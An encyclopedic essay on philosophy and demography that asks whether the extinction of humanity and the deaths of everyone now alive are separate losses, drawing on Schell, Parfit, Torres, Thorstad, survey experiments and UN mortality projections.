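# Extinction of the human species and the death of everyone now alive: one existential risk or two?

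## Two different losses: the people now alive and the human species

Human extinction is the end of the species *Homo sapiens*. Writers on the subject usually have in mind a catastrophe such as a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war, an engineered disease, or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A catastrophe that caused extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive and end the species, so no more humans would ever live. Because both losses would happen at once, most discussions give them one name and treat them as one disaster. The broader term "existential risk" also covers both, along with some futures in which civilisation survives but permanently loses most of its potential.

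Either loss can happen without the other. People die every day while the species continues, and the species could end without anyone dying early. The distinction matters in practice because a policy can make the species safer while shortening the lives of people now alive, or lengthen their lives while making extinction more likely. Whoever decides on such a policy needs to know which loss they are trying to prevent.

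Crossing the two losses gives four cases:

| | Loss of the species | No loss of the species |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the people now alive | An asteroid kills everyone | Generations replace one another in the ordinary way |
| No loss of the people now alive | A last generation lives out its natural span and has no children | The people now alive go on living, and so does the species |

### A line of descent and the people in it

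*Homo sapiens* is a line of descent from parents to children, so it can continue after everyone now alive has died. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead, yet the species is far more numerous now than it was then. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, the American journalist Jonathan Schell wrote that an organism heads towards death from birth, whereas a species has "no fixed term" and can go on for as long as its surroundings permit.

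The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, compares the human race to a forest. Every tree in a forest will die, so anyone who wants to keep the forest has to keep planting. With the Great Sphinx of Giza things are different: people can look after the one they have and never carve another. A species of mortals is like the forest, and preserving it takes a steady supply of new members. (How many trees make a forest, or how many humans make a humanity, she leaves open.)

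Replacing the dead with new individuals keeps a species going, but it doesn't help those who died. If a woman dies at forty and her daughter lives to ninety, the family line continues, but the woman has still lost half her life. Her daughter's ninety years don't make up for that loss, because her daughter is a different person.

Finneron-Burns concludes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict. She uses the example of climate change. If it threatens extinction, which is disputable, people could lower the risk by giving up much of their meat, travel and household appliances. Humanity would probably last longer, but the people living through the cuts would be worse off, possibly to the point of real suffering. She does not say how to weigh the two. Many people now alive would also gain from a cooler planet, which complicates the example, but the two goods can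 still conflict in the way she describes.

She uses "humanity" to mean more than the species. Her definition requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so a virus that destroyed everyone's ability to reason would end humanity even if *Homo sapiens* kept reproducing. The biological test counts the species as extinct when its last member dies. This test is cruder, but anyone can apply it.

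### Killed together, or dead in the end

"Everyone now alive dies" can mean that a single catastrophe kills them all (the killing reading) or that each of them has died, whether from the catastrophe or from a stroke in old age (the any-cause reading).

If deaths from any cause count, the death of everyone now alive is practically certain. The longest documented human life, that of Jeanne Calment in France, lasted 122 years. Unless medicine overcomes ageing, almost everyone on Earth today, including newborns, will be dead in about 120 years, even without a catastrophe. Schell took this for granted when he wrote that extinction is in one sense less terrible than death, because extinction, unlike death, can be avoided.

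The four-cell table only works if one changes reading halfway through. Generational replacement counts as a loss of the people now alive only if deaths from old age count. A childless last generation counts as sparing them only if deaths from old age do not. Holding each reading fixed gives a different sorting:

| What happens | What is lost, killing reading | What is lost, any-cause reading |
|---|---|---|
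| An asteroid kills everyone | People and species | People and species |
| Generations replace one another | Neither | People only |
| A last generation has no children and dies of old age | Species only | People and species |
| Medicine overcomes ageing, and the people now alive live on as humans | Neither | Neither |
| The people now alive live on, but as beings of another kind | Species only | Species only |

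On the any-cause reading, the species cannot end while the people now alive survive, because they are members of it. The only exception is the bottom row, where they survive by ceasing to be *Homo sapiens*. On the killing reading, there are almost no cases in which a catastrophe kills everyone now alive but the species survives, because new humans would have to be produced afterwards, for instance from frozen embryos.

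A good part of the dispute about extinction depends on which reading someone has in mind. Suppose a technology that would have stopped people dying of old age is delayed by ten years. On the killing reading, the delay kills nobody, since those who die in the meantime die as people always have. On the any-cause reading, everyone the technology would have saved in those ten years counts as a loss. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about the delay and still disagree about whether it harmed the people now alive.

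The confusion turned up early on LessWrong, an online forum. *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a thread opened in November 2009, collected questions for one of the forum's founders. A commenter there argued that as long as humans have not solved death, they are already in an extinction scenario, because if everyone dies and the number of humans is finite, there will be a last human who dies. Other readers voted the comment down, and the commenter asked why.

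The best answer was that solving death would require curing old age as well as preventing extinction, while extinction can be prevented without curing old age as long as couples keep having enough children to replace themselves. Somebody else added that whatever made the number of humans finite would probably also limit the length of a human life, in which case curing old age would not get round the argument either. That seems correct. The "last human" argument is valid, but it applies to any finite future whatever people do about ageing, and it gives no reason to think that the last human is near.

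The person who had drawn the asymmetry also guessed that the commenter's underlying view was perhaps that the species might as well go extinct once everyone now alive had died. The commenter replied that this was not quite right, because they placed no intrinsic value on individuals not yet born, some on the species, and more on the individuals now alive.

### Whose lives count

That ranking is part of an old disagreement in moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might never be born also count.

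Suppose a world of ten people can choose between two futures. In the childless future, each of them lives eighty good years, for a total of 800. In the future with children, they give up ten years apiece to raise ten children, who then live eighty good years each, for a total of 1,500. On the person-affecting view, the childless future is better because ten people each gain ten years and nobody is worse off, since the children never exist. On an impersonal view that adds up years of good life, the future with children is better by 700 years.

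Even if the ten gave up seventy-nine years each, the total would still be higher with children, 810 to 800. With real numbers the imbalance is much larger. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humans lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion more people might live, which is more than 60,000 for every person now alive.

A February 2021 essay in The New York Review of Books discussed *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. By the reviewer's calculation, if each century of civilisation is worth V and the one-in-six risk continues, the future is worth about 6V in expectation. Halving the risk permanently would raise this to 12V, a gain of six centuries of everything people now value. Reducing the risk to the natural background level of one in 10,000 per century would raise it to 10,000V.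 The reviewer feared that people who reason this way would become "moral slaves to that future", obliged to give up more as they made it safer.

According to the essay, Ord as a younger man sometimes took comfort in the opposite idea, that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since merely possible people cannot suffer from never existing.

A person-affecting view that counts only "everyone now alive" covers a different set of people each day, and more than 100 million babies a year join it. One participant in the LessWrong exchange pointed out that someone who cares only about the people alive at this moment would want to bind their future self to keep caring about those people and nobody else. If this worked, by 2045 they would be indifferent to every teenager on Earth. A person-affecting view can avoid this problem by counting everyone who will exist whatever anyone now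 chooses. That includes a great many people who are not yet alive, so a person-affecting view is not quite the same as caring about the eight billion people alive today.

Impersonal views do not have to add up lives, either. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that one can honour this by keeping humanity going and flourishing without making it as numerous as possible. Finneron-Burns objects that the argument slides between humanity and individual humans. If the value lies in individual humans, respecting it does not oblige anyone to create more of them, and the species ends if nobody does. If the value lies in humanity, someone has to explain how humanity can last without more humans. Her forest example suggests an answer, since a person can care about a forest and plant trees for its sake. But this assumes that the forest matters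 over and above its trees, and people with person-affecting views deny that humanity matters over and above individual humans.

### From the "second death" to the "genetic category"

Schell called the loss of the species the "second death" and distinguished it from the deaths of individuals: "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." He described two catastrophes to separate the losses. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people on Earth, but a few million survive on a planet that is still habitable, and perhaps one day repopulate it. Billions die early, but the species survives. In the second, a substance gets into the environment and sterilises everybody but does no other harm, so the species slowly dies out as people die at their usual ages. In a nuclear war that killed everyone, both losses would happen together, and Schell thought that people already staggered by billions of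 deaths might never notice the loss of the species.

Schell recognized that a reader might be unmoved by extinction because people are going to die anyway, and asked, "can everything be taken away from us twice?" His answer drew on Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world, the cities, institutions, art and science that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. Extinction would end that world, which individual deaths leave intact. A private individual may have nothing more to lose after dying, but Schell denied that the individual's losses were the right measure.

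Schell also ranked the two losses. He considered the death of everyone alive an unimaginable loss, but thought the cancellation of all future generations would in a sense be "even huger". The philosopher Jeff McMahan was not persuaded, as he explained in *The End of the Future*, his review for the London Review of Books that July. One of Schell's reasons was that the living need successors, because art, work and marriage lose much of their point without them. McMahan granted this but observed that other things can damage people's lives just as badly without being as dreadful as extinction.

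Schell's other reason was that future people would be glad to have lived, or that their living is simply good. McMahan asked readers to imagine that humans could settle a second planet, roughly doubling the number of people who will ever live. Not settling it would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If extinction is so bad because of the good lives that never happen, then staying on one planet is just as bad, and hardly anyone believes that. Schell evidently wanted the human race to be spread out over time, but counting lives does not support that preference. McMahan's objection is strong, and it removes one easy argument for calling the second death, that of the species, the larger loss, though it is still a separate one.

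Schell thought that nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and with it the conditions for human life. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, that theory has not held up, and Ord thinks even a nuclear winter would be unlikely to kill everyone. Neither point weakens Schell's distinction between the two losses, because the two imagined catastrophes that illustrate it only needed to be conceivable.

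The philosopher Émile Torres has since drawn a related distinction between Going Extinct, the process or event by which humans disappear, and Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. It is modelled on the difference between dying and being dead, either of which a person can dread without dreading the other. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity but mean different things. One is thinking of the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would then never exist.

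Torres uses the term "equivalence view" for the position that extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad for the people it happens to, through suffering and early death. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what is lost once no humans exist. Torres holds an equivalence view, on which the badness of extinction depends heavily on how it happens. If everyone freely chose not to have children, extinction need not involve anything bad. If everyone died instantly and painlessly, whether extinction was bad would depend on whether death can harm a person who never feels it.

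Torres's pair does not exactly match the two losses in the table. Going Extinct concerns whoever is alive when the end comes, and if it comes in the year 3000, that will be nobody who is alive now. Neither of Torres's terms covers ordinary ageing, because nothing goes extinct when one generation replaces another. Counting old age among the losses requires the any-cause reading instead.

In 2025, as part of an argument against delaying AI, Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and its economics, complained that people who fear extinction often value humanity as an "abstract genetic category" that reproduction preserves, instead of caring about the individuals who are alive. In the discussion that followed, he coined the word "shumanity" for the set of all humans now living, and used "humanity" for the set of all who could ever exist. Shumanity normally disappears through old age, while humanity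 continues. Barnett cares mainly about shumanity. He compared devotion to the species with a nationalism that puts the survival of the nation above the welfare of its people.

The comparison has some force against anyone who values the genome for its own sake. It has less force against Schell, who feared for the common world and for the people who would never be born into it, and said very little about genes.

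## A catastrophe that kills most people compared with one that kills everyone

Schell thought that the loss of future generations was a greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and McMahan doubted his reasons. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared the two losses in a thought experiment that people still argue about. He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is obviously the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and near-extinction is greater than the difference between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to say that the first difference is greater, but he thought the second was much greater.

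Whether he was right depends on whom one counts. A war that killed 99 per cent of the eight billion people now alive would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Killing the survivors as well would add only 80 million deaths. If only people now alive count, the step from peace to near-extinction is ninety-nine times as big as the step from near-extinction to extinction.

We can also count later generations, assuming that the survivors' descendants soon fill the world again and that Sagan's 500 trillion future people are still to come. The loss from the 99 per cent war remains 7.92 billion lives, because later generations will exist, though with different people in them. Extinction also kills the last 80 million people and prevents the 500 trillion from ever living.

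| Who counts | Lives lost between peace and the 99 per cent war | Further lives lost if the war kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| People now alive and all later generations | 7.92 billion | About 500 trillion |

The step to extinction is the larger one even if humanity would otherwise have lasted far less than ten million years. The two steps are equal if extinction prevents 7.84 billion future lives, which is less than eighty years of births at more than 100 million a year. Even if unborn people count for less than the living, the step to extinction is larger with 500 trillion of them in prospect, as long as each counts for more than about one 64,000th of a person now alive. Parfit had an even longer future in mind than Sagan. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that if the whole of that possible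 history were a day, what has happened so far would be "only a fraction of a second".

A government could reach opposite decisions on the two counts. Suppose it has the money to remove either a one-in-a-thousand chance of the 99 per cent war or a one-in-two-thousand chance of the war that kills everyone. If it counts only people now alive, removing the first risk saves 7.92 million lives in expectation (deaths multiplied by their probability), and removing the second saves 4 million. If it also counts future people, removing the second saves about 250 billion.

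### Ten billion deaths in two worlds

Parfit's step to extinction adds 80 million deaths as well as the end of the species, so it mixes the two losses slightly. Torres separates them completely in a thought experiment. World A has eleven billion people and World B has ten billion. The same catastrophe kills exactly ten billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Torres asks whether the catastrophe is worse in World B and whether a man, Tom, who caused both would have done something extra wrong there.

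Someone with an equivalence view answers no to both questions. The best argument for this is that a worse catastrophe ought to be worse for somebody. Ten billion people die in each world, and they lose the same things. The people who would have been born later in World B never exist, so they cannot lose anything. Jan Narveson's person-affecting utilitarianism leads to this answer. So does T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges an act by whether it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, since people who never exist cannot reject anything. World A may even be sadder for a while, with a billion bereaved people living in the ruins.

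Equivalence theorists can still take extinction very seriously. A catastrophe that kills everyone has the highest possible death toll, and Torres thinks that this alone justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. Torres also suggests that dying in an extinction could be worse than dying in another disaster, because people who know that nobody will survive lose the usual consolation that it isn't the end of the world. That would make World B's catastrophe worse on an equivalence view too, but only by the amount of extra anguish, and not at all if the end came without warning.

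Further-loss theorists think World B's catastrophe is much worse, so they have to explain how it can be worse without an extra victim. Their best reply is that most people already care about future lives in a way that doesn't depend on there being victims. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, works through this reply in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian begins by saying that a very successful donor might prevent 10,000 early deaths. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a billion billion people will eventually live, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million gives life, in expectation, to 100 million people.

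The non-utilitarian replies that nobody benefits from being made more likely to exist. He cares about the people climate change will hurt in eighty years, because their lives will go worse. But any serious climate policy changes who meets whom and which sperm reaches which egg, so the people alive in eighty years will be different people from those who would have existed without it. Hardly any of them could complain that the policy, or the lack of one, had made their life worse. Anyone who still wants the policy must care how good future lives are, regardless of who lives them.

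So he narrows his position to say that improving lives matters but adding lives is neutral. The utilitarian has two arguments against this. In the first, five billion future people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. Raising them to 8.1 and adding five billion others at 7 looks better, since the original people gain and adding the others is supposed to be neutral. Moving all ten billion to 8 looks better still, because half of them lose a tenth of a point and the other half gain a whole one. The final world seems better than the original but differs only in having twice as many people, so adding them was apparently not neutral.

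The other argument starts with the asymmetry between miserable and happy lives. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to prevent lives so miserable that the people living them would wish they had never been born. If preventing happy lives is neutral, then the future can add harm but no good, and extinction becomes something to hope for. But a person who would accept a 99 per cent chance of a vast flourishing civilisation along with a 1 per cent chance of an equally vast dystopia must think the flourishing one is at least about a hundredth as good as the dystopia is bad. If each would contain a billion billion lives, even a hundredth represents a great deal of value.

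This is awkward for an equivalence theorist, who wants the state of the world after extinction to be neither good nor bad. To keep it neutral, the theorist seems to have to deny that preventing the miserable lives is an improvement, which few people will do. But the further-loss side also has a problem. If value is the sum of everyone's well-being, then a world of horribly suffering people plus enough people with mediocre lives is better than a world where everyone flourishes. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian can't answer the arguments but isn't convinced by them, and feels tricked. Karnofsky himself sympathises with both sides. If he had a billion dollars to give away, these arguments alone would lead him to spend a good part of it on existential risk, but probably less than half.

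A further-loss view need not count lives. The further loss may be Schell's common world, or science that nobody will finish, or the only beings known to act for moral reasons. McMahan's second planet is no objection to such a view, because art and science continue whether or not anyone settles another planet. But these losses are very hard to compare with ten billion deaths, whereas adding up lives at least lets us say how much worse World B's catastrophe is.

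### What people say when asked

Parfit guessed how most people would compare his three outcomes, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this by asking people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction itself. Of these, 78 per cent called it bad, and on average they felt strongly that humanity should prevent it (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, they averaged 4.5, close to the midpoint, so as a group they favoured neither of Karnofsky's two positions.

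The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. The control group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more believable that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers call extinction "uniquely bad" if the second difference is greater.

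Four other groups answered altered versions. One read about catastrophes that killed zebras. Another read about catastrophes that made 80 or 100 per cent of the world's population sterile but killed nobody. A third read the control version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity might recover if some people survived. The fourth read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans.

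| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) |
| Sterilisation | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) |
| Long-term reminder | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) |
| Utopian future | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) |

So Parfit was right about most people. He was also right about students at Oxford, his own university, though less clearly. Among them, 24 of 65 found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, and 63 of 82 did in the utopian one. The exception was a group of 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), who named existential risk as their most important cause. Even in the control version, 24 of 28 people from this group found extinction uniquely bad.

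The sterilisation version matters most here because it keeps the loss of the species but removes the killing. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 per cent in the control version to 47 per cent in the sterilisation version. In the United States it rose from 19 to 29 per cent, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). In the two samples combined, it rose from 22 to 39 per cent. It seems that some people care about the loss of the species, but that billions of violent deaths distract them from it. This fits Schell's suspicion that the deaths in a nuclear war might hide the loss of the species.

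Even when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, most participants still thought the difference between no catastrophe and one affecting 80 per cent of people was greater than the difference between 80 and 100 per cent. One likely reason is that sterilisation also harms the living, since many people want children. Sterilising 80 per cent of the world affects some 6.4 billion people, and sterilising the rest affects another 1.6 billion. The experiment therefore reduces the harm to the living but doesn't eliminate it. Participants also had to work out for themselves that universal sterility means extinction, and some may have expected doctors to find a way to restore fertility.

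The majority answer in the control version also doesn't show that most people hold an equivalence view. Suppose someone thinks that killing the last 1.6 billion people is as bad as killing 4.8 billion, because the species ends with them. That person gives the end of the species twice the weight of the last 1.6 billion deaths but still finds the first 6.4 billion deaths worse, so the researchers would record them as not finding extinction uniquely bad. Asking which of two differences is greater doesn't measure how large anyone thinks the further loss is. The researchers also put the key question only to people who had given the expected ranking, about four in five of the British control group, so the shares leave out anyone who thinks extinction would be a good thing. Reminding people to think about humanity's long future comes close to telling them which answer the researcher has in mind.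 Schubert and colleagues read the results as a sign that people neglect the long term until someone brings it up. That is plausible, but these data can't rule out that participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The American and Oxford samples were the researchers' own replications. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later ran surveys in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but did not repeat the three-outcome question. Between 66 and 70 per cent of people considered extinction within a century bad, while 21 to 27 per cent considered it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying, so they had in mind both the end of the species and the deaths of individuals.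 They also tended to think extinction bad even if it was painless. That doesn't separate the two losses as the sterilisation version does, because a painless extinction can still kill everyone early, and most participants had imagined a catastrophe that did.

Caring about the further loss did not make preventing extinction a high priority. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. One explanation would be that people put those already alive first, but Coleman and colleagues note that they did not properly test this.

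### If the danger never goes away

The 500 trillion people in Parfit's comparison are those who will live if humanity avoids one particular war, but something else might kill everyone a century later. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think the danger is high, such as Ord with his one-in-six estimate, should for that reason expect less benefit from averting any one catastrophe.

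His starting point is a model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is (1 − r), of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

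If someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is the product of the two, f × v, because r cancels. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. The gain can't exceed the value of one century, because f can't exceed 1.

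This greatly narrows the gap in Parfit's comparison. Sagan's 500 trillion lives over ten million years is five billion lives a century. With a 20 per cent risk in each century, the expected number of future lives is four centuries' worth, or 20 billion. The step from near-extinction to extinction is then about two and a half times as big as the step from peace to near-extinction, instead of 63,000 times. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war also need three centuries to repopulate the world, with hardly any births in the meantime, the step from peace to near-extinction becomes the bigger one. The war then causes the loss of about 18 billion present and future lives, and extinction adds only 10 billion, because humanity would probably not have lasted long enough to enjoy much of its recovery.

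When the risk is higher, the people now alive also receive a larger share of the benefit from prevention, though still less than half. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth saves, in expectation, 160 million of the people now alive and adds 500 million future lives. Cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth adds as many future lives but saves only 16 million of the people now alive.

Thorstad tries several ways of raising the value of the future again. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. On the original model, even reducing the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present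 century.

Reducing risk does have very large value if we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon drop to almost nothing. With two dangerous centuries at 20 per cent risk per century and a risk of 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. With fifty dangerous centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, followed by a long and happy life, with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on staying alive over the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

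He doubts the arguments for a short time of perils. Nobody has explained how humanity would grow wise enough, quickly enough, to cut the risk many times over. The economic model behind the hope that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety ties risk to consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids much better than against an engineered disease or a hostile AI. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

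Thorstad's argument is sound, but it should fully persuade only someone who is nearly sure that the danger will last. Someone who gives the two-century version above a one-in-ten chance, and assumes that the cut in risk is otherwise worth next to nothing, should still value it at about sixteen centuries in expectation. That is far from astronomical, but it is not small. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and that some measures may be worth their cost for the people now alive.

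### Whether the population would recover

Parfit's reversal also depends on the 99 per cent war leaving the long-run population roughly unchanged. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad lists neglect of population dynamics among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of preventing extinction. The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) take these dynamics into account in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. They accept for the sake of argument that every good life counts equally, whenever it is lived, and ask whether survivors would have enough children for the population to catch up with what it would have been without the catastrophe.

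They compare catastrophes by a "long-term value ratio", the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction takes 100 per cent of both, so its ratio is 1. They assume that governments already spend enough on each danger that another dollar would protect the same number of people now alive, whichever danger it went towards. If so, a donor who also cares about later generations should give to work against the danger with the highest ratio. If populations recover from catastrophes short of extinction, those catastrophes have ratios below 1, so extinction ranks highest.

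Standard models of fertility give three different predictions about whether a population recovers from a catastrophe. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half of humanity dies, the survivors have twice as much land each, grow richer and have more children until the population returns to its former size. If social norms determine family size, survivors have the usual number of children, and a population that loses half its members stays at half the size it would otherwise have had. In the model of the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that a population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13 per cent, but that after a bigger loss the proportional shortfall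 grows over time. They warn readers not to rely on those figures.

Under the model based on social norms, Parfit's war leaves the population 99 per cent lower for good. It therefore prevents 495 trillion of the 500 trillion future lives, and extinction would prevent only the remaining 5 trillion. The step from peace to near-extinction is ninety-nine times as big as the step from there to extinction, the same ratio as when only the living are counted.

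A war would wreck factories and cities too. If it kills half the people and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay the same and, in the economic models, people have no reason to change the size of their families. In a short summary of the later published version, Alexandrie adds that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people.

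The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000. If that person is also given an average share of the world's capital, for another $40,000, the rescue increases the population without making anyone poorer or changing how many children people have. In the Barro–Becker model, this increase is permanent. If the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, a figure that other philosophers have used to argue for preventing extinction, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives. The same philosophers estimate that $100 spent on preventing engineered and natural pandemics adds 200 million. In this model, an ordinary death from malaria also cuts off future births, which Schell thought of as the mark of extinction, and so carries a small share of the further loss.

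Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take the estimate literally, since it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model holds for ever. After a 99 per cent war, the survivors' descendants could close the gap in about 4,600 years, a small fraction of ten million, if they grew only 0.1 per cent a year faster than the population would otherwise have grown. Models built to explain modern birth rates cannot rule out such a small difference over such a long time. But many countries now have too few births to replace the people who die, and a population that keeps shrinking will reach zero sooner if it starts from 80 million than from eight billion. The models do show that Parfit's reversal depends on the assumption that the population would recover.

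None of these doubts affects the smaller count. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and that the case for doing so does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many decisions. They think democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument to guide policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They propose standard cost–benefit analysis instead. If that analysis counts only the people now alive, it gives a government a very strong reason to prevent a war that kills 99 per cent of them, and a reason only about 1 per cent stronger to prevent an equally likely war that kills them all.

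## Ordinary ageing: everyone now alive dies and the species continues

If no catastrophe happens and medicine improves only at its usual pace, everyone now alive will die and other people will gradually replace them. This future counts as a loss only on the any-cause reading.

### How quickly the people now alive will die

The rate at which people now alive die matters to anyone who hopes a treatment for ageing, perhaps developed with the help of advanced AI, will arrive in time for them. In an online argument about AI, one participant posted a ChatGPT table estimating how many of the people alive in 2025 would be dead after each decade. Its estimates match United Nations projections for the first ten years but are far too high after that.

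Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) lists the UN's projected deaths for each year to 2100, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a population of 8.23 billion for 2025. Dividing the total deaths from 2025 to a given year by 8.23 billion gives an upper limit on the share of people alive in 2025 who will have died by then, because some of those who die will have been born after 2025.

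| Years after 2025 | Share dead, ChatGPT's table | Share dead, upper limit from UN projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 18% |
| 30 | 49% | 29% |
| 40 | 74% | 41% |
| 50 | 86% | 55% |

The true shares are probably at most a few percentage points lower, since people born after 2025 will still be under fifty in 2075. About half of the people now alive should therefore still be alive then.

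Two simpler checks give similar results. Everyone aged 25 or over in 2050 was already alive in 2025, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019) projects 6.34 billion such people, which puts deaths after 25 years at about 23 per cent. The United Nations' newer *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over in the late 2070s. All of them are alive today, and they alone make up 27 per cent of the 2025 population, whereas ChatGPT's table has only 14 per cent surviving to 2075.

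The table came without a method, but it seems to treat the world's population as much older than it is. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* puts the median age at 31. If the oldest always died first, 49 per cent could be dead after thirty years only if nearly everyone now over 31 had died by then. The youngest of them would be only about 61, and global life expectancy is already 73.

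The UN figures assume no cure for ageing and no great catastrophe, and they project that life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. This measure applies one year's death rates to a whole life. Brookings' *Living into the 22nd century* reports that allowing for improvements in those rates during a person's lifetime adds almost ten years on average, and that almost two-thirds of today's newborns will live to see the next century.

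The human population, meanwhile, is growing. The UN projected 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025, and it expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. By 2075 most people alive will have been born after 2025.

### How births offset one risk but not the other

Economists have long held that mortality makes people impatient, since anyone who puts off a pleasure may die before enjoying it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate the risk of dying while others live on from the risk of dying with everyone else, and ask how each affects people's willingness to wait.

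In their model, humanity goes extinct each year with probability M. If it survives, each person dies that year with probability m, whatever their age. A person's chance of being alive in t years is therefore (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ. If u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consuming an amount c, a selfish person with no other reason for impatience values their future at

u(c₀) + (1 − m)(1 − M)u(c₁) + (1 − m)²(1 − M)²u(c₂) + …

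The two risks enter this calculation in the same way, because a selfish person has no reason to care whether they will die alone or with others.

Growiec and Prettner then replace the person with a dynasty (or a community or nation) that values its descendants' consumption as much as its own. If the birth rate is b, the dynasty's size is multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − m) every year until extinction reduces it to zero. The weight on consumption one year ahead becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so the weight is 1 − M. Individual mortality then no longer affects the weight, but extinction risk still does, because after an extinction nobody is left to have children.

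The table shows this effect in the weight that each puts on consumption fifty years from now, if births keep the dynasty at a constant size.

| Yearly risk of individual death and of extinction | Selfish person | Dynasty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 58% | 95% |
| 2% and 0.1% | 35% | 95% |
| 1% and 1.1% | 35% | 58% |

An extra percentage point of risk reduces a selfish person's patience by the same amount, whether the risk is of individual death or of human extinction. The dynasty becomes less patient only when the extinction risk rises.

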